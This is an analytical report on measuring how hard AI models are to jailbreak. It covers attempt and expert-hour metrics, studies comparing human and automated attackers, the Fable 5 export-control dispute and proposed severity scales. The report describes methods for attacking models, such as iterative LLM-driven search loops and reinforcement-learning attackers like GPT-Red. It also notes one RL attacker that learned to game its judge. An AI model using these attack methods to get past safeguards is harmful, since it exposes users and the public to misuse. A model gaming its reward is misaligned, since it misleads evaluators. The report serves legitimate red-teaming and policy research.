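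The leaderboard doesn't penalise a model for refusing harmless requests. Fable 5's service blocked every plain harmful request in all five domains before the model generated a response. That is the right result, but a filter broad enough to block harmless requests could also produce it. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as biology and passed him to a weaker model. This is only one anecdote, and a test with harmless questions from the same five domains would show how often it happens.

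FAR.AI uses the same components to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which a model meets if "no known or readily discoverable instance" of these jailbreaks can reliably produce operational help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues intend the standard as a floor, so passing it doesn't show that a model is secure. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that its competitors already block.

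This makes sense for a first standard, because a failure comes with a working example that the developer can check. But the chance of passing depends on how many combinations the tester tries. If one combination in 10,000 were universal, a model would have a 90% chance of passing a random search of 1,000 combinations but only a 5% chance of passing one of 30,000. A regulator or buyer relying on the standard would need to specify the size of the search, the judges and their error rates.

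### Counting attempts

Attempts are easier to compare across models than dollars because they don't depend on what a company charges per query. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. It covers 54 models and includes both single prompts and longer conversations. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it is 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

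If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 71 attempts to break GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and 18 to break Gemini 4 Neon. The chance of at least one break in 100 attempts would be 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 99.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Neon would be about four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to break on a single attempt, but only about 1.3 times as likely to break within 100.

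Attempts don't all have the same chance of success, and averaging over goals can hide how hard some of them are. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on half of the goals and 0.1% of the time on the rest. The easy goals take 10 attempts on average and the hard ones take 1,000, so the average over all goals is 505. Dividing 1 by the average success rate, which is about 5%, gives only 20. To estimate the number of attempts, a tester has to calculate it for each goal separately and report the spread.

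Counting attempts also gives a long, carefully planned conversation the same weight as a prompt that took a second to generate. And a break on one goal is much easier to achieve than FAR.AI's universal jailbreak, so Gray Swan's rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, even for the same model.

### Counting expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on safeguards there, compared two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes this as a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system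 it had tested.

Expert time includes the work of thinking up an attack and adapting it to the target, which dollars and attempts don't measure. It also shows how uneven a single model's safeguards can be. Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. The most recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' targeted investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. The gap within one model supports this, since its general ability was the same in both tests.

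Davies called time "a pretty rough metric", and the 40-fold figure shows why. The testers broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else spent inventing it, while the seven hours presumably include some invention. This inflates the ratio. The testers also improve with practice, which has the opposite effect because it makes newer safeguards look weaker than the same team would have found them earlier.

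Each of the two times also seems to come from a single search. If a team is equally likely to succeed at any moment, search times vary so much that one 10-minute search and one seven-hour search are compatible with average times that differ by anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of about 1,600. The other gaps Davies reported make a real improvement much more plausible than no improvement, but the 40-fold figure is imprecise.

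Reported hours also differ in whose work they include. The 3,700 hours behind the one universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public challenge include everyone's work, while the 27-hour average from its later bounty covers only the people who succeeded. The institute's figures are also times to success, but for a specialist team. A company can use times like these to estimate how long its safeguards would hold against skilled attackers. To estimate how often a large group of less experienced people would succeed, it needs the total hours, including those of people who failed.

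The UK institute's testers, who had privileged access, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, a model that passed FAR.AI's test. A researcher also claimed in July 2026 to have broken Fable 5. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but a few hours at most to break any of the open-weight models FAR.AI has tested.

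## Human and automated attackers tested on the same targets

FAR.AI's software and the UK institute's specialists had different access, goals and budgets, so their results for GPT-5.6 can't show whether people or software are better at breaking models. That requires testing both on the same targets, which several teams have tried since 2024. In their results, software went from far behind people to apparently ahead of them on average success rate. However, none of the comparisons was even, and the most recent ones mostly concern prompt injection rather than harmful answers to a user.

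### Two earlier comparisons

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, compared experienced red-teamers at the data company Scale AI with six automated methods. Both tried to make four hardened versions of a small Llama 3 model comply with 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same request without seeing each other's work. An attack by either side counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged it successful.

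| Defence | Goals achieved by people | Goals achieved by any of the six automated methods |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, open version | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet, Gray Swan's closed model | 70.4% | 0% (its developers' figure) |

Cygnet looked like the strongest of the four in automated tests, but people broke it more often than they broke the open version of circuit breakers. Cygnet's automated figure comes from a separate test, so its two columns aren't strictly comparable.

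The human attackers could hold a conversation, while every automated method had to succeed with a single prompt. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. People achieved 71% of goals on average across the four defences, but only about 6% with a single message. They would surely have achieved more than 6% if they had been limited to one message, but the study can't show how much of their lead came from skill and how much from the conversation. Two of the six automated methods had a different advantage, because they could use the model's internals. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison, and note that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more.

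The average time a successful attack takes can be a misleading measure of robustness. In the study, successful attacks on the open circuit breakers took 13.9 minutes on average, compared with 17.3 minutes for latent adversarial training, even though people succeeded less often against circuit breakers. These averages leave out everyone who failed, and the 30-minute limit cut off the slowest attacks.

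In the second comparison, automated attacks seem to do better than manual ones. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a training site run by the security company Dreadnode. Its 30 challenges mostly asked users to extract a secret or misuse a connected tool, and the site checked each solution automatically. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

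These percentages compare groups of people who chose their own methods. Mulla and colleagues counted anyone who mixed manual and automated attacks as automated, and 187 of the 347 cases in the automated group were mixed. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the automated group had far more chances to succeed. The researchers also had to infer who was automating, partly from the number of requests. They labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual, so somebody who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure.

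The automated group's higher success rate isn't simply due to choosing easier challenges. Weighting the manual success rate on each challenge by the number of automated users who tried it gives about 48%, almost the same as the original figure. Leaving out two challenges that few people tried by hand narrows the gap from 22 points to about 17. The remaining gap could come from automation, persistence or skill, which can't be separated using this data. The result suggests that a person with a script is a more dangerous attacker than a person without one, but it doesn't show that software alone outperforms people.

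### Twelve defences and a human contest

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published a much stronger test of automated attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. The defences fell into four groups:

- Three add instructions to the prompt.
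- Three train the model on known attacks.
- Four use a separate filter to detect attacks.
- Two hide a secret test that an attack should disturb.

The researchers chose an attack method for each defence and adapted it to that defence. For most of the prompt injection defences they used a search that works roughly as follows:

1. The software keeps a pool of earlier attacks, with the target's responses to them.
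2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of these and writes new versions.
3. The software runs the new versions against the defended system, and another model rates each one from 1 to 10.
4. The most promising versions go back into the pool, and the cycle repeats for up to 800 queries.

For other defences, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model itself. The attacker had 32 separate sessions per case, with five tries in each, and received the target's response and a score after every try. This allowed 160 tries per case in each pass through the data, far more than a typical automated benchmark allows.

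Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The search did worst against a filter called PIGuard, but it still succeeded 71% of the time when the filter protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. A set of stored attacks can reveal little about a model's robustness. On GPT-5 Mini, a standard attack supplied with the benchmark never worked, with or without a defence, while the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence.

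Only two of the 12 defences were meant mainly to stop harmful answers, and both were tested only with automated attacks. An attack using reinforcement learning achieved 98% of its goals against one of them, RPO, and 100% against the other, circuit breakers. A year earlier, Scale AI's human red-teamers had achieved 51.7% against circuit breakers, and six older automated methods together had achieved 8.3%. The newer attack probably used information that a chat user wouldn't have, because its score depended partly on how likely the model was to produce a chosen harmful text. The two studies may also have used different versions of the defence. Even so, the 8.3% was clearly due more to the weakness of the automated attacks of the time than to the strength of the defence.

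The human attackers in the study competed in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest covered only prompt injection, using scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for AI agents. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, revise their text and try again. A program checked whether each attack had worked, and people judged appeals.

The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence:

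| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The other two contestants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

People clearly did better as a group, but up to 500 of them tried each scenario, and it counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. The automated search ran only once per scenario. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success, two runs would break 90% of scenarios and four would break 99%. The real gain would be smaller, because later runs would often fail on the same scenarios as the first. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would improve the search's results considerably.

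Individual contestants' results were closer to those of the automated search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best beat the search by six percentage points, or about two scenarios, and the other two did worse than the search. Three people are too few to represent skilled attackers in general, and contestants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. The result is good evidence that a large crowd finds attacks that one run of this search misses, but little evidence that a typical expert would beat the search.

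The contestants and the automated attacker also had different information. The contestants didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one, but they could watch the agent work in real time and learn from one scenario to the next. When the target used a filter, the automated attacker received the filter's verdict and confidence score.

Success rates per submission would be a poor way to compare human and automated attackers. The contest offered $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to submit shorter versions that were more likely to fail. Contestants also attacked each model with and without a defence, and their success rate was higher with the defence in 17 of the 30 published pairs of results. The defences probably didn't weaken the models that often. Contestants may have practised on one version before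 attacking the other, or the two versions may have drawn different people.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is a version of GPT-5.5 with further training as an attacker. According to OpenAI, this training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red played against several defending models, which were learning at the same time:

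1. The system gives the defender an ordinary task, such as researching a question online, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal and a place to put its attack, such as one search result.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it.
3. It submits a final version, and automated checks reject any that break the rules.
4. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one for resisting and finishing its task.

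As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find others.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI took scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 prompt injection contest, removed the contestants' attacks and had its models write new ones against GPT-5.1. Ordinary GPT-5.5 had about the same average success rate as the human attacks when it wrote one attack without testing it, and did significantly better when it could test its attacks on the target. GPT-Red, which could also test its attacks, had the highest average success rate and succeeded in far more scenarios than people did.

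The result for ordinary GPT-5.5 is in some ways more surprising. Unlike the contestants, GPT-5.5 couldn't see how the agent responded before submitting an attack. It also hadn't been through GPT-Red's training, so anyone with access to a similar model might get comparable results.

GPT-Red's lead over people is harder to interpret because it had two advantages that the contestants probably lacked. It often had access to the probabilities that the target assigned to possible words, which can show that a failed attack came close to working. It had also trained extensively against OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1 seems to have been held out of that training, but it is closely related to models that were included. The contestants had to divide their effort among many unnamed models.

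The size of the lead also depends on which human attacks the average covers. An average over all attempts would include first drafts and beginners' attacks, while GPT-Red's score counts only the version it submitted. Counting a scenario as broken whenever any contestant succeeded would make the human success rate much higher, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 in the same contest. GPT-Red beat the human average on GPT-5.1, but that doesn't show that it beat the best contestants or all of them combined.

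OpenAI says the result doesn't mean that GPT-Red is "universally better than human red-teamers", because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't cover. A fairer test would give skilled people and GPT-Red the same number of queries and the same feedback on a model that neither had seen before, with results reported separately for the best person and the whole group.

Two other tests of GPT-Red included no human attackers. In the first, GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. In the second, OpenAI gave GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. The two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This comparison has fewer confounding differences than the one with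 people, because both attackers used the same tools and differed only in their training. However, it covers only ten tasks, with three runs for each attacker.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4%. None of the contestants' old attacks worked, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. These results don't show whether GPT-Red is better than people at attacking GPT-5.6, because the human attacks were a fixed set written for other models, while GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to this one. GPT-5.6 had also been trained on GPT-Red's earlier attacks, so the rate below 4% may understate what an unfamiliar attacker could do.

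### Different judges, different winners

Any comparison between attackers depends on who decides what counts as a success. In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, for example, some teams built safeguards for coding assistants and the other teams built software to attack them. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the attacking systems, which had 200 conversations with each of five defenders in the second tournament. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, flagged some of the attacks as successful, and human annotators flagged others.

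| Defender | Successes credited by the tool | Successes credited by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 46.0% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 3.0% |

(The paper gives 15.5% as the tool's overall figure for Defender 5, but its own breakdown by type of attack comes to 12.5%.)

Defenders 2 and 5 tie for the most robust by the tool's count, and Defender 1 is third. By the human count, Defender 1 is the most robust and Defender 2 is next to last.

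The attack methods also rank differently depending on whether the tool or people count the successes. Against Defender 4, a method that asked the assistant to translate code from one programming language to another had a success rate of 67% by the tool's count and 10% by the human count. A method that used reinforcement learning to steer the conversation had a success rate of 35% by the tool's count and 31% by the human count.

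For every defender, the two columns add up to within about a percentage point of the overall success rate, so hardly any attack can have received credit from both the annotators and the tool. The figures don't show that the annotators rejected most of the successes that the tool had accepted. The annotators may have reviewed only the conversations that the tool hadn't already flagged, or the two may have been looking for different things, such as insecure code and help with a cyberattack. Either way, the data can't show how often a person and the tool would disagree about the same conversation. To find out, the organisers would need to have both judge a random sample.

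The choice of judge also affected how the attacking teams ranked. Horal and colleagues had the second-highest final success rate in that tournament, but they report that human annotators validated more attacks from their team than from any other. They might have placed first if only people had scored the tournament.

A judge can also affect which attacks the software makes. RedTWIZ used its own automated judges to decide which methods to use more often, so a mistaken verdict could lead it to choose the wrong methods later. *ASTRA* (2025), which describes another attacking system and seems to cover the same tournaments, reports that the system's success rate against one team fell by about 20%, and attributes the drop mainly to errors by the system's own judge. Judges also commonly count failed attacks as successes. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning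 could learn to raise its score without achieving its goal, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Human attackers can exploit a weak judge too, as some did in Anthropic's first bounty, but software that makes thousands of attempts to maximise a score is especially likely to find the judge's mistakes.

### Success rates, variety and new kinds of attack

Between late 2025 and mid-2026, software went from roughly matching the better individual contestants to exceeding the average human success rate. The two results come from different scenarios and measures, so they don't show exactly how much software improved. But ordinary GPT-5.5 could match the human average with a single untested attack, so software is very likely now better than a typical contestant at prompt injection in a given scenario. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 comparison between software and a whole crowd,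 where people had their clearest lead.

A high success rate doesn't require many different attacks. Horal and colleagues compared several ways of dividing 200 attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet among seven methods. One planner used the same method 198 times and scored 70.5%. Another spread its attacks over four methods and scored 65.5%. The first planner looks better on a leaderboard, but a developer would learn more from the second, which found successes with three methods instead of two. (RedTWIZ's own automated judges produced these scores.)

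GPT-Red's developers had a similar problem in early experiments with a single defender, where the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders helped. When an early version was trained against nine models, the attacks it found for one didn't always work on the other eight, which suggests that it was adapting to each model. OpenAI describes the final model's attacks as strongly diverse, but bases this on reading them. A count of how many distinct weaknesses GPT-Red and the contestants each found in the same model would be much better evidence. Human attackers don't necessarily add variety either, since FAR.AI's expert succeeded in mostly the same places as its random search.

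There is even less evidence about discovering new kinds of attack. GPT-Red found one type that was new to OpenAI, and other researchers independently described the same type at around the same time. So software can sometimes find a technique before its developers know of it. But GPT-Red's training specified what to achieve and where to put the attack, and Gray Swan's contestants also worked within scenarios that others had designed. Neither had to notice that an overlooked part of a product could be attacked. An open-ended bounty gives people a reason to look for such weaknesses, and a comparable test for software would have to let it choose its own target and method.

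These results may not carry over to jailbreaks that seek harmful answers. A program can usually check whether an agent sent an email or deleted a file, which gives attacking software a clear signal to learn from. It is much harder to judge whether an answer about a weapon is accurate enough to be dangerous. The defences also differ, because an agent can learn to ignore instructions from a web page, but a chatbot has to take its user's request seriously before deciding whether to refuse it. OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks of this kind and on attacks that build up over several turns.

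Among these studies, only the one from 2024 directly compared people and software on harmful requests, and it used small models and automated methods that are now out of date. In the closest recent test, reinforcement learning had a 100% success rate against circuit breakers, but the test included no human attackers. GPT-5.6 shows the risk of using prompt injection results to fill this gap. It resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's attacks in the contest scenarios, but not the UK institute's universal jailbreaks.

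## The Fable 5 dispute and the attempt to score severity

In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI's search the following month found no universal jailbreak for the model. The dispute that followed the restriction was mainly about how serious the reported jailbreak was, which the industry had no agreed way to measure.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 along with Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers found a way past the filters meant to keep the public from using Fable 5's hacking ability. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on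 June 11. The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

### The concern and the reply

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). An administration official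 said that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. So the government was worried about the capabilities behind the safeguards, and treated the jailbreak as a sign that others could reach them.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a small number of minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It later reported tests in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

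These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report weren't dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon used code with publicly known or planted flaws. If the flaws are easy enough for Haiku to find, a model with Mythos's full ability will do no better than a model with none of it. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If the technique got Fable 5 to find those, the government's concern would have been justified. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its account doesn't include this comparison.

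Katie Moussouris, a security expert who serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did help repair it. She adds that the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. She calls this the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders and "not a guardrail bypass." She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

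More than 80 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter says that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good" at it, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report when they signed, so their signatures are evidence of how much defenders value these models but don't support her account of what the researchers did. The security writer Bruce Schneier didn't take Anthropic's side. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), he called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Mythos and said that people had bypassed its restriction within days.

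Moussouris and Schneier use different success criteria, so they could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether this was a jailbreak. Anthropic's criteria don't settle the question either. In a list it later published of what the filters should block, the company classes finding flaws that other tools can already find as "low-risk dual use". The filters block many such requests as a safety margin, and Anthropic isn't very concerned when one gets through. It classes developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which the filters are meant to stop. Most of the Amazon report seems to belong in the first category, while the one exploit demonstration looks more like the second. Anthropic counts all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor. Moussouris doesn't mention an exploit, but she and Anthropic could be describing the same code, since a script may test a repair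 by trying to exploit the flaw.

### One finding against thousands of hours

Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" without finding a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one that unblocks a wide range of cyber abilities, though Anthropic's statement gives no numerical cut-off. The Amazon finding was a narrow jailbreak, so it doesn't contradict this result.

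The testing is also less reassuring than it sounds. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 hours, the calculation used for Anthropic's first bounty gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak discovered per 670 hours. CyberScoop reports a total of 1,000 hours, which would raise the bound to one per 330 hours.

Some testers had made partial progress. Citing Anthropic's own documentation for the model, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. "No universal jailbreak" therefore did not mean that the safeguards had stopped every attack.

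A third kind of evidence came from 0DIN's catalogue of known attacks. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026) reports 11 working jailbreaks on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. But the suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum, and the comparison depends on how much of the catalogue 0DIN had tested. If Fable 5 were exactly as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, 0DIN would have found 11 after testing about an eighth of the catalogue.

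(0DIN also attributes the government's order to a different jailbreak, one that a well-known researcher called Pliny the Liberator had publicised. Anthropic and Nolan both trace the order to Amazon's report, and CyberScoop says that officials were alarmed by reports from Amazon and another researcher.)

### The 99% block rate

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and says that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This figure can't be turned into an attack success rate of under 1%, because it covers only one technique. The overall rate is

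ASR = *w*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *w*)*q*,

where *w* is the share of attacks that use the known technique, *b* is the block rate for it, and *q* is the success rate of all other attacks. Suppose that a tenth of attacks use the known technique and the classifier blocks 99% of those. If other attacks work 5% of the time, the overall ASR is 4.6%. If they work half the time, it is 45%. The block rate is 99% in both cases.

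Even the 4.6% holds only if attackers keep using a method that has stopped working. Once they stop, *w* falls to zero and the block rate no longer matters. It does show that Anthropic fixed what Amazon reported, but the block rate for variants the classifier hadn't seen in training would be more informative, as with reworded probes.

Anthropic says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about whether a filter could stop this particular technique, but right that stopping it would have a downside.

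The classifier's benefit is less clear. Anthropic's system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could identify the same flaws, so an attacker who wanted those outputs would probably lose very little from the block. The classifier would matter more if the technique could also have reached abilities that only Mythos has, which the tests did not settle.

Anthropic says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter bases the lifting of the controls on Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change, but without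 a stated success rate or severity level, neither Anthropic nor its competitors can tell what kind of finding would lead it to do so.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading such findings, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

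- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- *Breadth* is how many different offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill in using AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get 0.

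The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the final level, for example when a narrow technique has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of the worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks scores CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, scores CJS-0.

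The stopping rule puts a great deal of weight on one judgment. Capability gain has a maximum of 4. Assuming that the other axes do too, three invented jailbreaks could score as follows:

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trick, no help beyond existing tools | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Scoring stops (CJS-0) |
| Public trick, slight help | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
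| Confidential technique, expert-level help | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The first two rows differ by one point on one axis, but one is rated informational and the other scores 13 out of 16. The technique that gives slight help also outranks the one that gives expert-level help, because adding the scores lets easy access make up for a small gain. That ranking may be right for deciding what to fix today, since nobody else has the confidential technique yet, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the technique leaked. Multiplying the scores would remove the jump between the first two rows, but it would also give 0 to anything confidential.

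On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique would presumably score 0 for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, however easy it was to find and use. An official who thought the technique gave even slight access to Mythos's abilities would score it at least 1 for capability gain, and its rating could be several levels higher. The scale wouldn't have resolved the June dispute, but both sides could have used it to see that they needed to measure capability gain.

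CNAS had proposed a rival set of four axes a few days earlier. Its *universality*, *unlocks* and *diffusion* roughly match breadth, capability gain and the two measures of access. The fourth, *depth*, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. CJS has no counterpart to depth, which seems a serious omission for a model whose main danger is planning whole attacks on its own.

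### Severity against a moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that produces the same output today has a capability gain of 0 and is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

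CJS levels can therefore be compared only if each is reported with a date and a list of the tools used as the baseline. Otherwise, a developer's record could improve over time just because other companies' models had caught up. The baseline also makes the scale unsuitable for measuring total risk. Suppose five companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Jailbreaking any one of them adds nothing that the other four don't already offer, so all five companies could have clean records even though attackers can get plenty of help from their models.

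0DIN's JEF formula has the opposite weakness. It gives higher scores to jailbreaks that work on many vendors' models and many subjects, but has no term for what an attacker could get elsewhere. If 0DIN applied it to cyber tasks, a technique that worked on every vendor, model and subject with 80% fidelity would score 9.4 out of 10. On CJS, the same technique would be level 0 if weaker models give the same help when asked directly. A technique that got a single, perfect answer from one model would score only about 3.5 on JEF with the current caps, but Anthropic's reviewers could raise its CJS level considerably if that answer revealed an unknown flaw in widely used software.

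The two approaches conflict most over a technique that works on every leading model. JEF would score it close to the maximum. Under CJS, the score depends on whether the baseline includes what other jailbroken models can do. If it does, the technique's breadth could lower its score, because each model's forbidden help would also be available from the others. Anthropic could avoid this by excluding from the baseline anything the same technique unlocks.

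### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it also launched a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of the model. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the programme's terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but the programme doesn't pay for submissions. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

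Anthropic's paid bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has much stricter terms. Researchers must apply, and they can't disclose even fixed jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. But Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants free access to a version of the latest model with its current filters, which lowers the cost of searching. Because the terms differ, public reports about Fable 5 will tend to concern cyber, while the people who search for longest may be working on weapons jailbreaks, which can earn a bounty. A count of published jailbreaks by subject would therefore be poor evidence of which safeguards are weaker.

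Like Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix. They also call for public grading rules, an independent appeal against a developer's grade, and programmes that stay open all year. In the longer run they propose a clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once and publish figures for each model. The model for this is CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. An early tool called FLARE-AI, released in July 2026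 by researchers at several US universities, already sends AI reports into CERT/CC's process. (Gleave's FAR.AI tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how this turns out.)

CNAS would give much of the same job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants and test it on other companies' models before the government chose a response. Those steps would have produced most of the evidence that was missing in June. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Commerce official responsible for export controls later told Congress that the order on Fable 5 hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. A government body would have the authority to act on a finding, but after June some researchers may hesitate to report their findings to it.

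### Withheld findings and public rankings

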